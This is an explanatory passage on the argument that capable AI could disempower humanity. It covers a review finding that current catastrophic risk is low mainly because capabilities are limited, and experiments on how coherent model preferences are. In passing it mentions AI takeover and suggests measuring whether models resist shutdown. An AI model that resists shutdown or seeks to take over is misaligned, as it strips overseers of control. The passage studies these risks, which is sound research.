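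No AI system has come near to disempowering humanity, but this is weaker evidence against the argument than it may seem. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

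If they are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence about whether the argument is sound, because a system that cannot take over will not do so, whatever its goals. Tarsney also showed that the theory is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and nobody can safely experiment with such agents. Researchers can still test the earlier steps of the argument, for instance by measuring whether models resist shutdown more or less often as they take on longer tasks.

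### Evidence about coherence

The coherence argument has some experimental support. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of described outcomes. The choices of more capable models contained fewer cycles like the fruit trader's, and a single utility function described them better. The argument predicts this result, which does not depend on whether any theorem makes such consistency inevitable.

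It supports the mild conclusion more than the one about danger. The models had to pick one option from each pair, so it is hard to tell a real preference from an answer the model gave only because it had to choose. A model can also rank described outcomes consistently without acting to bring them about. To support the claim about danger, researchers would have to show that a model's stated rankings predict what it does over a long task when nobody has asked it to pursue those outcomes.
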